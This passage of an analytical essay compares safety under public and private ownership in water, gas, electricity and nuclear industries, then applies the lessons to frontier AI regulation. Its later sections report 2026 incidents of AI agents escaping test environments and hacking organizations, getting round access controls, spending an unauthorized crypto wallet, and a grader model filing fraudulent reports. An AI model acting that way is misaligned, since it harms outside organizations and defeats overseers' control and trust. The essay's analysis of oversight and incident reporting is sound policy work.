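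Towns that privatized might also have been growing richer or opening better clinics. Galiani and colleagues tested this by separating the deaths by cause. Deaths from infectious and parasitic diseases, which dirty water can spread, fell significantly. Deaths from causes unrelated to water did not change with privatization, although better clinics or higher incomes should have reduced some of those too. The railway and reactor studies have no check as good as this one. Still, the check does not rule out something that affected only waterborne disease, such as a campaign to treat diarrhoea in the same towns at the same time.

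The effect was three times as large in the poorest areas, most likely because of new connections. More households there had no piped water, and a family that replaces a shallow well with clean tap water benefits far more than one whose existing supply improves slightly. Private operators extended the networks, but profit alone did not lead them to serve the poor. In Buenos Aires, many poor families could not afford the original connection charge, and a renegotiation in 1997 moved much of the cost onto all customers' bills.

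There are two good objections to treating this as a general case for private ownership. First, Argentina's public water companies had been short of money for years, so the study compares private operators who could invest with public ones who mostly could not. A public company with the same funds might have laid the same pipes. Second, the data end in 1999, before the peso collapsed in 2002 and the government froze water prices. In 2006 the government cancelled the Buenos Aires concession, complaining of missed investment and poor water quality, and set up a state company to replace it. *Water of Life* (2005), a Marginal Revolution blog post that praised the paper, concedes that water is hard to privatize well because it is a natural monopoly.

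The danger that fell in Argentina was also unusual because it came from lacking a service. Children were dying without it, so a company that wanted more customers had a reason to protect them. Railways and reactors mostly endanger people by operating, and selling more train journeys or electricity does not make anyone safer.

### Tap water and sewage in England and Wales

Before 1989, ten public water authorities supplied about three-quarters of the population of England and Wales, alongside 29 smaller water companies that were already private. Some of the public authorities' equipment was in very poor condition. *Evaluating the Privatisation of the English and Welsh Water Industry* reports that by 1986–87 more than a sixth of Severn Trent's water mains were over half blocked, and there were 4,500 pollution incidents in a year. The article attributes these problems to the government's drive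 for economic efficiency. Ministers could have raised charges or relaxed the limits on borrowing while the industry was still public, but they chose to do so by selling it.

Investment in water rose from an average of £1.1 billion a year in the decade before the 1989 sale to about £2.5 billion a year in the five years after it. Holder (1998), in *Privatisation and Competition*, a review of the British utility sales, explains that investment had been held back because state enterprises usually could not borrow from private lenders. New treatment works therefore had to compete with other government spending. Private companies could borrow, and the price regulator let them charge customers for the work. Water prices rose 37 percent in real terms between 1990 and 1994.

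After privatization, a larger share of tap-water samples met the legal standards. River quality improved markedly, more beaches passed European tests, and fewer homes were at risk of sewer flooding. Holder finds it hard to believe that the utilities would have improved as much in public hands. But he acknowledges that nationalized industries had been improving throughout the 1980s, including some that nobody planned to sell. He also acknowledges that there are almost no data on their service quality before the sales, because they had largely regulated themselves.

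Scotland is a rough comparison. It kept its water industry public, came under the same European laws, and now also has tap water that passes more than 99.9 percent of tests. Good drinking water probably required money and enforceable standards, both of which the sale brought to England and Wales, but it evidently did not require private ownership.

The record on sewage is much worse. The Environment Agency, which regulates river pollution in England, recorded 2,801 pollution incidents by water companies in 2024. Of these, 75 were serious, up from 47 the year before. Storm overflows, the outlets that release diluted sewage when rain fills the sewers, spilled for about 3.6 million hours that year.

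Comparing those 2,801 incidents with Severn Trent's 4,500 may make the private companies look better than they are. Severn Trent was also responsible for controlling river pollution in its region, so its figure may include pollution from farms and factories. Spill totals are also hard to compare over time. Only about 7 percent of England's storm overflows had monitors in 2010, and all of them had monitors by the end of 2023, so much of the apparent rise in spills over that period came from the added monitoring. The increase in serious incidents between 2023 and 2024 is harder to dismiss, though one year may be unusual.

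The same companies, with the same shareholders, run an excellent drinking-water service and a poor sewage service, so ownership cannot explain the difference. The conditions under which the companies provide each service explain much more of it.

| | Tap water | Sewage |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers from a failure | The company's own customers | Swimmers, anglers and wildlife downstream |
| When a failure breaks the law | When water is unfit to drink or misses a set standard | Depends on the permit; a spill in heavy rain can be lawful |
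| Measurement | Frequent samples, audited by a specialist inspectorate since 1990 | Few overflow monitors until the 2010s; companies test their own treated sewage |

Suppose a company can spend £1 million to prevent either ten tap-water failures or ten illegal spills, and pays a £200,000 penalty for each one the regulator detects. If the regulator detects 90 percent of tap-water failures but only 10 percent of spills, preventing the failures saves £1.8 million in penalties and preventing the spills saves £200,000, so only the first is worth the money. These figures are invented, but the companies face choices like this. A public company whose managers answered for tap water but not for rivers would have much the same reason to neglect its sewers.

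Leakage is a similar case. The companies lose roughly a fifth of the water they put into their pipes, although this is less than in the mid-1990s. For years Ofwat, the price regulator, expected them to repair leaks only until the next repair would cost more than the water it saved. An owner would follow that rule anyway, and it protects rivers from being drained only if the calculation includes the cost of the damage.

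The regulators share the blame for sewage. After 2010 the government sharply cut the Environment Agency's budget for environmental protection, while Ofwat pressed the companies to keep bills down. The government had sold the companies free of debt, but by the mid-2020s they owed more than £60 billion. When interest rates rose, this debt left the weakest companies with little money for repairs. Private ownership matters more here than it does to the contrast between drinking water and sewage, because a publicly owned authority would not have paid dividends to outside shareholders while its debts grew.

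In July 2025 the Independent Water Commission, led by the former central banker Jon Cunliffe, recommended abolishing Ofwat and having a single body regulate prices, drinking water and water pollution. Lord Cullen had argued for separate regulators on the railway. The commission wanted one regulator to be able to see when a price limit would leave a sewer unrepaired. But a combined regulator under pressure over bills may give way on pollution in private, whereas two separate bodies would have had to argue about it openly. The government had told the commission not to consider nationalization, so the fact that the commission didn't recommend it is not evidence for private ownership.

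### Walkerton: a public utility and a private laboratory

In May 2000 contaminated tap water killed seven people in Walkerton, a small town in Ontario, and made about 2,300 ill. The province had cut its inspection staff and closed its testing laboratories in favour of private ones. New Internationalist's *Privatization* (2003), a fact sheet from a campaigning magazine, lists the outbreak among the disasters of privatization for that reason. However, the province had privatized only the testing, and a public body, the town's utilities commission, owned and ran the water system.

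A public inquiry under the judge Dennis O'Connor found that heavy rain around 12 May had washed bacteria from cattle manure into a shallow well. Enough chlorine would have killed the bacteria, but for years the utility's staff had added too little and logged false chlorine readings. On 15 May they sent water samples to a private laboratory, which found *E. coli* and told the utility on 17 May.

The laboratory reported the contamination only to the utility. When the province closed its own laboratories to municipal water samples in 1996, it did not legally require private laboratories to report contamination to the environment ministry or the local health officer. Provincial guidelines recommended such reports, but the laboratory considered the results confidential to its client. The utility's manager then hid the results from health officials who called to ask whether the water was safe.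 The officials worked out from the pattern of illness that it was not, and on 21 May they warned residents to boil their water.

O'Connor found that a prompt report from the laboratory would have led to a warning at least two days earlier and prevented 300 to 400 illnesses. It would probably not have saved those who died, most of whom had already drunk the water by then. Continuous chlorine monitors at the well would have prevented the outbreak, but the ministry's inspectors failed to require them.

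Private testing made the outbreak larger but did not cause it. Staff at the government laboratory had worked for the public and routinely told officials about bad results, so nobody had needed to write the duty down. Private laboratories worked for whoever paid for the test, and no rule required them to tell officials as well. Evans feared the same loss of information on the railway. A one-sentence reporting rule would have cost almost nothing, and Ontario introduced one within months of the deaths.

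### When one government regulates another

Walkerton's utility had also broken the rules for years without serious punishment. Inspectors had noticed that it took too few samples and added too little chlorine, but had relied on it to fix these problems voluntarily. Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, argue that we should expect such leniency when the regulator and the utility are both public bodies.

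In Konisky and Teodoro's model, an operator obeys a rule when *c + i < pf + r*. Here *c* is the direct cost of compliance, *i* is the trouble of raising the money, *p* is the chance of a penalty, *f* is the size of the penalty, and *r* is other losses from being caught, such as a lower share price. They assume that *c* and *f* are the same for all operators. But *i* is higher for a public agency, because its managers have to persuade politicians to raise charges. Its *r* is lower because it has no shareholders who might sell, and its *p* is lower because it is less likely to be punished. All three differences make the agency more likely to break the rule.

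The regulator also weighs whether to penalize a violation. Let *t* be the harm from tolerating the violation, *k* the burden of imposing a penalty, and *q* the chance that a court or legislature overturns the penalty, leaving the harm in place. The regulator acts when *t > k + qt*. If *t* is 10 and *k* is 6, it acts against a company with a one-in-ten chance of winning an appeal, since 10 is more than 7, but not against an agency with an even chance, since 10 is less than 11. Agencies have powerful allies: after the Tennessee Valley Authority lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, Congress exempted the dam from the law.

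Fines are also awkward, because they fall on the public the regulator is supposed to protect, and nobody can put a town's only water supplier out of business. The political scientists James Wilson and Patricia Rachal concluded in 1977 that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible."

Konisky and Teodoro tested the argument on American power plants and hospitals under the Clean Air Act, and on water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act. The air records covered 2000 to 2011 and the water records 2010 to 2013, according to Newswise. Public operators broke both laws more often and were less likely to be penalized. In an article for the London School of Economics, Konisky and Teodoro report that public water utilities had 14 percent more violations of health standards than private ones and were 29 percent more likely to break monitoring rules. Regulators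 were 3 percent less likely to take formal action against the public utilities.

That last figure is small and fits the theory less well than the others. If regulators punish public utilities almost as often as private ones, public utilities have little extra reason to break the law, so most of the gap in compliance must come from something else. One possible cause is the difficulty of raising charges. Another is that public utilities often have to serve places that no company wants to serve, in which case some of the gap reflects harder conditions rather than worse management. An earlier study by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec found little difference between public and private water systems when other things were equal, though Konisky and Teodoro read its detailed results as broadly consistent with theirs.

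Evidence on sewage is more favourable to public operators. *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, a University of Kansas paper by Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson, covers 2,515 large facilities regulated under the Clean Water Act in six American states from 1997 to 2016.

| | Municipal sewage works | Other government facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal discharges, compared with private facilities | More | Fewer |
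| Attention from regulators, compared with private facilities | More enforcement | Less |

Earnhart and Jacobson found that an enforcement action against a government facility was followed by fewer violations there, but they found no significant effect at private facilities. Municipal facilities also reported their violations more diligently than private ones. These findings contradict the idea that penalties do not work on public bodies, and partly contradict the idea that regulators spare them. Public managers may respond more strongly because they fear bad publicity, whereas a private firm may treat a modest fine as a cost of doing business.

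The two studies cover different laws and different facilities, so both may be right. Together they support the fairly narrow conclusion that public ownership does not remove the need for an outside safety regulator, and may make the regulator's job harder where the agency that owns the facility has political protection. Newswise reports that Teodoro himself warned against reading the results as a case for privatization.

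### Gas explosions before and after the sale of British Gas

Before the government sold British Gas in December 1986, a minister assured Parliament that the Health and Safety Executive would remain responsible for gas safety (Hansard, 1985). The government also sold the company whole, which makes this one of the cleaner British cases for testing the finding. Deaths from gas explosions are a direct measure of the danger to the public.

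According to the OECD report, the consultancy National Economic Research Associates compared the frequency of gas explosions, and electrical injuries to workers and the public, before and after privatization in a 1996 study. This is the gas and electricity research in the review by Egan and colleagues, which found no robust evidence that privatization had raised injury rates. Beck and Watterson object that only three of the eight British studies of health and safety in that review used any statistical test. Official figures show another weakness in a simple before-and-after comparison. Hansard (1989) gives the number of people killed or injured by explosions of piped gas in Great Britain.

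| Year | Deaths | Non-fatal injuries | Reporting rules | Owner of British Gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–82 | 37 | 168 | Old | State |
| 1982–83 | 28 | 116 | Old | State |
| 1983–84 | 27 | 124 | Old | State |
| 1984–85 | 41 | 181 | Old | State |
| 1985–86 | 27 | 166 | Old | State |
| 1986–87 | 12 | 58 | New | State until December |
| 1987–88 | 12 | 72 | New | Shareholders |

Deaths averaged 32 a year in the first five years and 12 in the last two, but the reporting rules changed in the same year as the sale, so the fall may not be due to privatization. Officials had previously reclassified an injury as a death if the victim died later. The new rules required the gas supplier to report the injury, but the supplier might never learn that the victim had died. The definition of a non-fatal injury also narrowed that year, from an overnight stay in hospital to a stay of more than 24 hours.

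It is hard to say how much of the fall was real. Even if it was real, private ownership would explain little of it, because shareholders owned the company for only the last third of 1986–87. A sudden deterioration after the sale is unlikely, since deaths and injuries in the first full private year were close to those of the year before, under the same rules. But one year is too short to show how a new owner affects the condition of pipes that last a century.

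Gas had also been dangerous under public ownership. Hansard (1973) gives provisional figures of 95 explosions that caused death, serious injury or serious damage in 1970, 68 in 1971 and 79 in 1972. In January 1985 gas leaked into a block of flats in Putney, south-west London, and the explosion killed eight people. *The Putney Explosion* records that Health and Safety Executive investigators worked with scientists from the state-owned British Gas Corporation, so the owner of the gas network was helping to investigate its own leak.

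When the government opened the household gas market to competition in the 1990s, it took more care over the industry's structure than it had with the railway. Each pipeline network had to have a system manager and a written safety case explaining how that manager would run it. The Health and Safety Executive had to accept the safety case before operations could begin (Hansard's *Gas Safety*). Britain's railway had no equivalent manager with authority over both wheels and rails.

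### Larkhall and the iron mains

On 22 December 1999 an explosion destroyed a bungalow at Larkhall, in the west of Scotland, and killed a couple and their two children. Gas had escaped from a corroded iron main belonging to Transco, the pipeline business of the former British Gas. In 2005 a court fined Transco £15 million, then a British record for a safety offence and more than the Hatfield fines combined. An earlier charge of culpable homicide, the Scottish equivalent of manslaughter, had failed on appeal because prosecutors could not attribute the necessary guilt to any senior individual, much as at Hatfield.

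Gas leaks from iron mains were killing people long before the industry was sold. In *Gas Explosions*, Eves recalls a series of explosions under British streets in the 1960s, when gas leaked from mains that the Victorians had laid a century or more earlier. Iron corrodes and cracks as the ground moves, unlike the polyethylene pipes that replace it. The state-owned industry began replacing the most dangerous mains in the 1970s, and its private successor continued, but so slowly that many of them would have stayed in the ground for decades.

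The owner of a gas network has little financial reason to replace iron mains quickly. Maintaining a reactor pays because it prevents lost output, but the gas that escapes from a leaking main is worth very little, and digging up a street is expensive. An owner who considered only these costs would leave most iron mains alone until they failed. Liability for an occasional explosion is too small and too uncertain to change that decision much.

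From 2002 the Health and Safety Executive required Transco to replace, within 30 years, every iron main within 30 metres of a building. The economic regulator let Transco recover the cost through customers' prices, so the company could not claim that it lacked the money and did not have to choose between safety and profit. In 2013 the Executive relaxed the programme by letting companies replace larger pipes according to risk.

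The order to replace the iron pipes also applied to later owners. Transco owned all eight of Britain's gas distribution networks until June 2005, when it sold four of them to other companies, according to UKOPA (2025), the pipeline operators' association. This is probably the best example in the British utilities of a private company dealing steadily with a slow, hidden danger. It needed a safety regulator to make a specific demand and an economic regulator willing to let customers pay for the work.

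### A worn hook in California

The Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E), a private utility with regulated prices, faced no such demand on its old power lines. On 8 November 2018, a worn hook holding up a high-voltage line in the hills of northern California broke. The live wire struck its steel tower and threw sparks into dry vegetation. The resulting Camp Fire destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people.

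The hook had hung there for nearly a century. State safety investigators found that PG&E had not sent anyone up the tower for a close inspection since at least 2001, and that a climber would probably have seen the wear. Workers had inspected the line from the ground or the air, where the worn part of the hook was hard to see. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that PG&E had told federal regulators in 2013 that it planned to renew towers and hardware on the line, but had then repeatedly delayed the work. It is unclear whether this work would have replaced the hook that broke.

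Price regulation can encourage such delays even though the regulator promises to cover a utility's costs. The regulator sets prices in advance from a forecast of what the company will spend. If the company spends less on inspection than forecast, it keeps the difference until the regulator next resets prices. It also earns a return for decades on new equipment but none on inspections. A utility under these rules may therefore prefer building new lines to inspecting the ones it has. The problem at Transco was different, because the company had little reason to pay for replacement itself.

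PG&E faced enormous possible losses because California's courts can make a utility pay for a fire its equipment started even if the utility was not negligent. The company filed for bankruptcy within three months, agreed to pay fire victims $13.5 billion, and pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. It was already on probation after one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno in 2010 and killed eight people. As at Railtrack, the prospect of ruinous liability did not protect people from a danger that managers had not measured.

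A public owner might not have climbed the tower either, because a government can also hold down electricity prices to please voters and leave too little for maintenance. Boylan (2018), in *Does Private Ownership Reduce Political Distortions?*, compared American electricity prices in election years with those in other years between 1964 and 2014, and found that private ownership does not necessarily reduce such political interference. A regulated private utility may therefore be short of money for the same reason as a public one.

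Publicly owned power lines also start fires. In October 2019 a branch blew onto a line belonging to Los Angeles's city-owned utility and started the Getty Fire, which destroyed ten homes. Comparing one such fire with the Camp Fire doesn't show whether public or private ownership is safer, because PG&E runs thousands of miles of line through dry forest and most public utilities in California serve towns. A fair comparison would count the fires each utility starts per mile of line in similar terrain and weather, but no study seems to have done this for public and private owners.

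Power cuts are more common than fires and easier to count. Holder's figures for Britain begin in 1985–86, about five years before the electricity industry was privatized, and show little long-run trend in reliability. Most of the variation comes from years with bad weather, and supply was at least no less reliable under private owners.

Other comparisons come from organizations with a stake in the answer. NERA's *Cost Efficiency and Customer Service Performance* reports that Britain's private networks greatly improved customer service while their operating costs per customer fell by about 5 percent a year. SSE, which owns some of those networks, paid for the study. *Electricity privatisation in Australia* (2022), from the electricians' union ETU, is subtitled "A Record of Failure".

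A distribution company loses little revenue when a line fails, so in 2002 Britain's economic regulator began paying companies that kept interruptions below a target and penalizing those that exceeded it. Interruptions have since roughly halved. The companies were private before and after 2002, and they responded when power cuts began to cost them money. Nobody has found an equally simple way to charge an owner for a hook that is wearing thin, because the harm isn't counted until the hook breaks.

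## Judging whether the evidence carries over to frontier AI

Regulators have applied evidence from one hazardous industry to another before. In August 2001, while American utilities were still selling their reactors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Effects of Deregulation on Safety* set out what other industries' experience implied for nuclear plants whose revenue would depend on market prices. Vicki Bier, an engineering professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, wrote it with four colleagues. Twenty-five years later, we can compare their warnings with what happened, which gives some idea of how far to trust similar inferences about frontier AI.

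### The 2001 forecast for deregulated reactors

Bier and colleagues studied US airlines and railroads, and British nuclear power. They left out telecommunications because safety is a secondary concern there, and trucking because it is less centralized and technically simpler than nuclear power. *Prof studies nuclear safety in deregulated landscape* (Meiller, 2001) reports that they drew on more than 250 documents and on interviews with industry, regulatory and labour representatives.

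Bier's team found that companies had shifted spending towards the work that kept them running. Airlines left longer gaps between engine overhauls without having more engine failures. Railroads halved their workforce but spent nearly five times as much on track. The team expected reactor owners to do the same, and worried about safety work that would bring in no money.

| What they expected or feared | What happened |
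|---|---|
| Owners would try harder to avoid shutdowns | Sold reactors ran more, and malfunctions probably did not rise much |
| Owners would seek more power and longer lives from their reactors | Deregulated owners were more than twice as likely to invest in a power increase; most American reactors got longer licences |
| Companies would cut staff, perhaps too far | Employment fell 18 percent at six sold plants, with no clear effect on safety |
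| Companies would merge, with confusion at first | Operators came to run far more reactors each, and larger fleets ran slightly better |
| Some plants would get into financial trouble and close | No American reactor closed permanently from 1999 to 2012; closures came after gas had become cheap |
| Safety work unrelated to output might lapse | Workers found the corrosion at Davis-Besse seven months after publication |
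| The NRC might have too few staff | Its staff had fallen from over 3,300 to about 2,800, but grew to nearly 4,000 by 2010 |

Bier and colleagues were right in their main forecast that deregulation need not harm safety, especially where safe operation and productive operation go together. Emergency shutdowns are the clearest example of that overlap.

The report was also right about where the danger lay. The NRC had just adopted a new inspection system, based on the assumption that performance indicators and routine inspections would reveal a poor safety culture. The agency's own advisory committee wanted more justification for that assumption, and the report passed on its doubts. Davis-Besse then scored well on the indicators while acid ate through the reactor's lid. The corrosion was already well advanced when the report came out, so the report deserves credit more for identifying a weakness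 in the inspection system than for predicting the failure. The NRC gave safety culture a larger place in its inspections in 2006.

The warning that the transition to markets would strain some plants financially was mistimed. The 2000s were very profitable, and the strain came a decade later. The warning about staffing was never properly tested, because the NRC started hiring again, mainly to review applications for new reactors.

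This record is good but easy to overrate, because the team set out to find possible harms and said what "could" or "may" happen. A long enough list of possible harms will include some that occur.

The most useful thing Bier and colleagues did was ask what else might explain each industry's good safety record. Airlines had benefited from decades of improvement in engines and training. Railroads had recovered financially just as federal inspection grew. British nuclear power had received large subsidies, and its regulator had hired extra staff before the sale. America's aviation regulator, by contrast, had lost about a fifth of its inspectors in the years after deregulation. The team cautioned that American reactors might not have such help. They did get plenty, first from high electricity prices and then, from 2016, from states that agreed to subsidize reactors at risk of closing.

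Anyone applying the nuclear evidence to AI should make the same check. AI would be a doubtful match by the study's criteria for choosing industries. It is capital-intensive and technically sophisticated, but the criteria also included strict safety regulation and usable accident data, which AI may lack.

### Five conditions from the cases

The cases suggest five conditions under which a private owner is likely to run a dangerous system safely.

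| Condition | Where it held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| An accident quickly costs the owner revenue | American reactors | Gas mains, sewers |
| A safety regulator can stop operation | American reactors, especially once they had shut down | City water supply |
| Small failures are frequent, and people report them | Emergency shutdowns of reactors | Injuries at Network Rail |
| One body answers for the condition of the equipment | British gas networks | Wheels and rails before Hatfield |
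| The owner can pay for repairs | American reactors in the 2000s | Penn Central, British Energy in 2002 |

These conditions come from a handful of cases and were chosen after the results were known, so they are reasons to expect safety rather than a formula for it. One condition can sometimes make up for the lack of another. Gas companies lose little when a main leaks, for example, but they replaced their iron pipes because a regulator ordered it and customers paid for it. Meeting several conditions doesn't guarantee safety either. Millstone's owner ignored five years of warnings even though it risked a ruinous shutdown.

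### What an incident costs an AI developer

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves, using software tools) at two leading developers broke out of test environments and hacked other organizations. Agents from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, breached Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its model, Claude, had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations.

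Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had to stop selling its models. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the European Commission asked both companies for information in October and may open formal investigations in December or January. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales, or about eleven days' revenue. The two Millstone reactors that eventually restarted had earned nothing for more than two years. The largest possible fine is therefore a small fraction of what a long closure costs a reactor's owner, and it would come many months after the incident.

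The companies have faced other consequences. OpenAI says it has blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring, both of which presumably slow its research or make it more expensive. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also reports a lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach. A large award could change the companies' incentives, but courts are slow, and the prospect of liability did not make PG&E inspect its worn hook.

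A more basic difference is that misbehaviour can help an AI agent finish its work. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that got round a government website's access controls after the site refused its request for data. The model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed records, and a second model grading the work marked some of the resulting answers correct. In another case, a model completed its task by spending cryptocurrency from a wallet nobody had given it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suspects that OpenAI's automated graders had rewarded successful cheating in earlier training, which would make such behaviour more likely.

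Bier's team expected safety to hold up best where it went together with productivity, as it does in a reactor, which produces less when it breaks down. An agent that breaks into a website, however, may produce more of what its developer is measuring, so in these cases safety and productivity conflicted.

Safety and profit go together when the customer is the one harmed. A business will stop paying for an AI agent that deletes its files, so developers have a strong commercial reason to prevent that. Similarly, English water companies take much better care of the tap water their customers drink than of the rivers downstream.

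### Who could stop a model

The European Union comes closest to having a regulator with the power to stop operation. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on the most capable models, and the Commission can restrict a model's sale or fine its developer. It has started to use these powers. Bot Mutiny, summarizing Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), writes that the AI Office requested information after judging the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient.

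It is unclear whether the Commission's powers cover the two breaches, because the Act exempts research and both happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute this. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could take a model off the European market but could do little about dangerous experiments before its release, as if the NRC could regulate the sale of electricity but not the reactor.

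In early December 2026, a US federal power to block an AI model existed only in proposals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a proposal that Anthropic drafted and shared with Congress, which was a variation on a bill called the Frontier Act. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, objected that it would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

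If no regulator can stop AI developers, the public depends on them to stop themselves. Calvin also complained that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable, whatever its competitors did. Amodei said the change was needed for flexibility and pointed to costly decisions the company had made for safety, such as delaying a model called Mythos. Both points may be fair, but a company that can revise its own rule for stopping is much less constrained than a reactor owner who needs the NRC's permission to restart.

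The AI industry has come close to producing the kind of safety case used in nuclear and gas regulation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues for the company's safety through numbered claims, such as the claim that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Unlike a British gas network's safety case, the report doesn't need a regulator's acceptance.

### Counting AI incidents

Small failures of AI systems are evidently common enough to study. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had described 19 on a public page. They are cases of what researchers call misalignment, in which a model ignores instructions or does something its developer did not authorize and would not have wanted. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first reports under the company's new disclosure framework. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*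 (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also introducing a process for raising safety issues internally.

This is an advance, but the count of 19 is nearly useless as a safety statistic because OpenAI decides what belongs on the page and which cases to call critical. Most of the incidents happened in May or June, and the company found or disclosed them months later, whereas an American reactor operator must tell the NRC about an emergency shutdown within four hours. The most recent incident, on 6 October, is especially awkward because the model at fault was a grader that tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation.

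Outside trackers cannot fill these gaps. Bot Mutiny keeps a public list of incidents involving OpenAI's agents, but the list can include only incidents that have already come to light. A company that looks hard for incidents and publishes them all will seem worse on such a list than one that does neither. People nearly misread Network Rail's injury figures in the same way.

California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, requires large developers to report only critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovering them. It defines these mostly as events that kill or injure somebody or that reveal a much higher risk of catastrophe, so a developer would probably not have to report a model that steals hospital statistics. The reports would therefore leave out less serious incidents, much as a railway's reports would leave out signals passed at danger if it reported only fatal accidents.

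The other source of information is outside review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's risk report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because they could rely on Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

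If an AI model is safe because its abilities are limited, that is much weaker reassurance than a good record at a nuclear plant. A reactor's maximum power cannot rise without the NRC's approval, whereas the reassurance about the model ends when the developer trains a more capable one. METR made a related point about a different risk, that AI will rapidly speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

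The reviewers' independence was limited too. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, though it did neither. Anthropic gave METR much fuller access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. By contrast, NRC inspectors work permanently at every American nuclear plant, and owners cannot veto their reports.

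Competition makes openness harder in AI than it was in nuclear power. When Bier's team considered whether market pressure would stop nuclear companies from sharing safety information, they noted an argument from the industry that it would not, because nuclear plants compete mainly with coal and gas plants and a serious accident at one nuclear plant would hurt them all. AI developers may also share the blame for a disaster, but they compete directly with one another, and a rival can learn how a company trains its models from a description of how one of them misbehaved.

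### Developers, hosts and customers

Responsibility for the 2026 incidents is fairly easy to assign, and easier than for the Hatfield crash, because OpenAI both trained the agents that attacked Hugging Face and was running the test.

The cause is still open to argument. In a letter it later walked back, Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration rather than as evidence that the model had bad goals. A test environment with an open connection and a model willing to attack through it might each have been harmless without the other, a little like the worn rail and the stiff suspension, so somebody has to be responsible for the combination.

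Responsibility becomes harder to trace once a developer sells access to a model. The developer trains the model, a cloud company may host it, and a customer gives it instructions, passwords and tools. If the model, acting as an agent, harms a fourth company, the developer may be the only one who can correct the model, the host may be able to cut it off fastest, and only the customer may know what it was supposed to be doing. The AI Act gives separate duties to those who provide models and those who use them. Britain's railway also had separate duties, but nobody had authority over the whole system.

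### Debts and commitments

Frontier developers have generally spent more than they earned, with investors covering the difference. Calvin's complaints include Anthropic's $500 billion of deals for computing power, though Amodei regards them as ordinary business. A large commitment doesn't by itself show that a company is insolvent, but it becomes dangerous if revenue falls while the payments stay fixed, as happened to British Energy when electricity prices collapsed.

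Bier and colleagues looked at whether poor finances are linked to poor safety. One study of airlines, using data from before deregulation, found no significant link. A more extensive study by the economist Nancy Rose found that less profitable airlines had more accidents, especially among smaller airlines. Among railroads, the link was strongest at companies that were losing money. Nobody has shown exactly how poor finances lead to poor safety.

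Uncertainty can have a similar effect on a solvent company. Investors in a risky business demand a high return, so its managers discount distant benefits heavily. Suppose a safety measure would prevent a loss of $100 million in ten years. At a discount rate of 8 percent, the measure is worth $46 million today, but at 20 percent it is worth only $16 million. An AI developer in a race whose winner nobody can predict probably has a discount rate closer to 20 percent than to 8 percent.

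The evidence on this condition is mixed. AI developers have not been short of money as the Penn Central was, and a developer that can raise billions can afford more safety staff. But it depends on investors' confidence, and if they suddenly lost it, that would be a bad time to rely on the developer's judgement. Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public will at least require it to publish regular accounts, so outsiders may see financial trouble coming. A failed developer would be easier to deal with than a failed nuclear operator in one respect, because its models could be switched off, although somebody would still have to guard them against theft.

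### Why neither comparison works yet

Extrapolating a trend requires a long record from before a change of ownership. Evans had 27 years of data on British Rail, with 71 fatal accidents. OpenAI's 19 incidents span about nine months, and no frontier developer has moved between public and private ownership. OpenAI did change from a nonprofit into a company with investors, but it kept no public count of misbehaving agents in its early years.

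The count also depends on how much the agents are used and how many incidents are reported. The expected number of recorded incidents is *r × u × d*, where *r* is the true number of incidents per hour of use, *u* is the hours of use, and *d* is the share of incidents that somebody detects and reports. Suppose *r* falls by half, *u* triples, and better monitoring raises *d* from 20 to 60 percent. Recorded incidents then rise to four and a half times their earlier number, even though the true rate per hour has halved. Evans could divide by train-kilometres and assume that nearly all fatal accidents were recorded. For AI, outsiders know neither *u* nor *d*, and both are changing quickly.

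A difference-in-differences study compares organizations that changed ownership with similar ones that did not. Davis and Wolfram could compare 48 reactors that were sold with 55 that were not, but frontier AI offers no such comparison because every developer is private. If a government took over all the developers in its country at once, there would still be no domestic comparison group.

A government that bought only one AI developer would learn little about how ownership affects safety. Suppose it bought one of five, and incidents then fell by more there than at the other four. If the purchase had no effect and the five firms were otherwise alike, the purchased firm would still show the largest fall one time in five, by chance. A test that compares whole firms this way can't reach the usual 5 percent significance level with fewer than 20 firms, however many incidents each records. The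 government also probably wouldn't choose at random. It might buy the developer in the worst trouble, which would be likely to improve under any owner.

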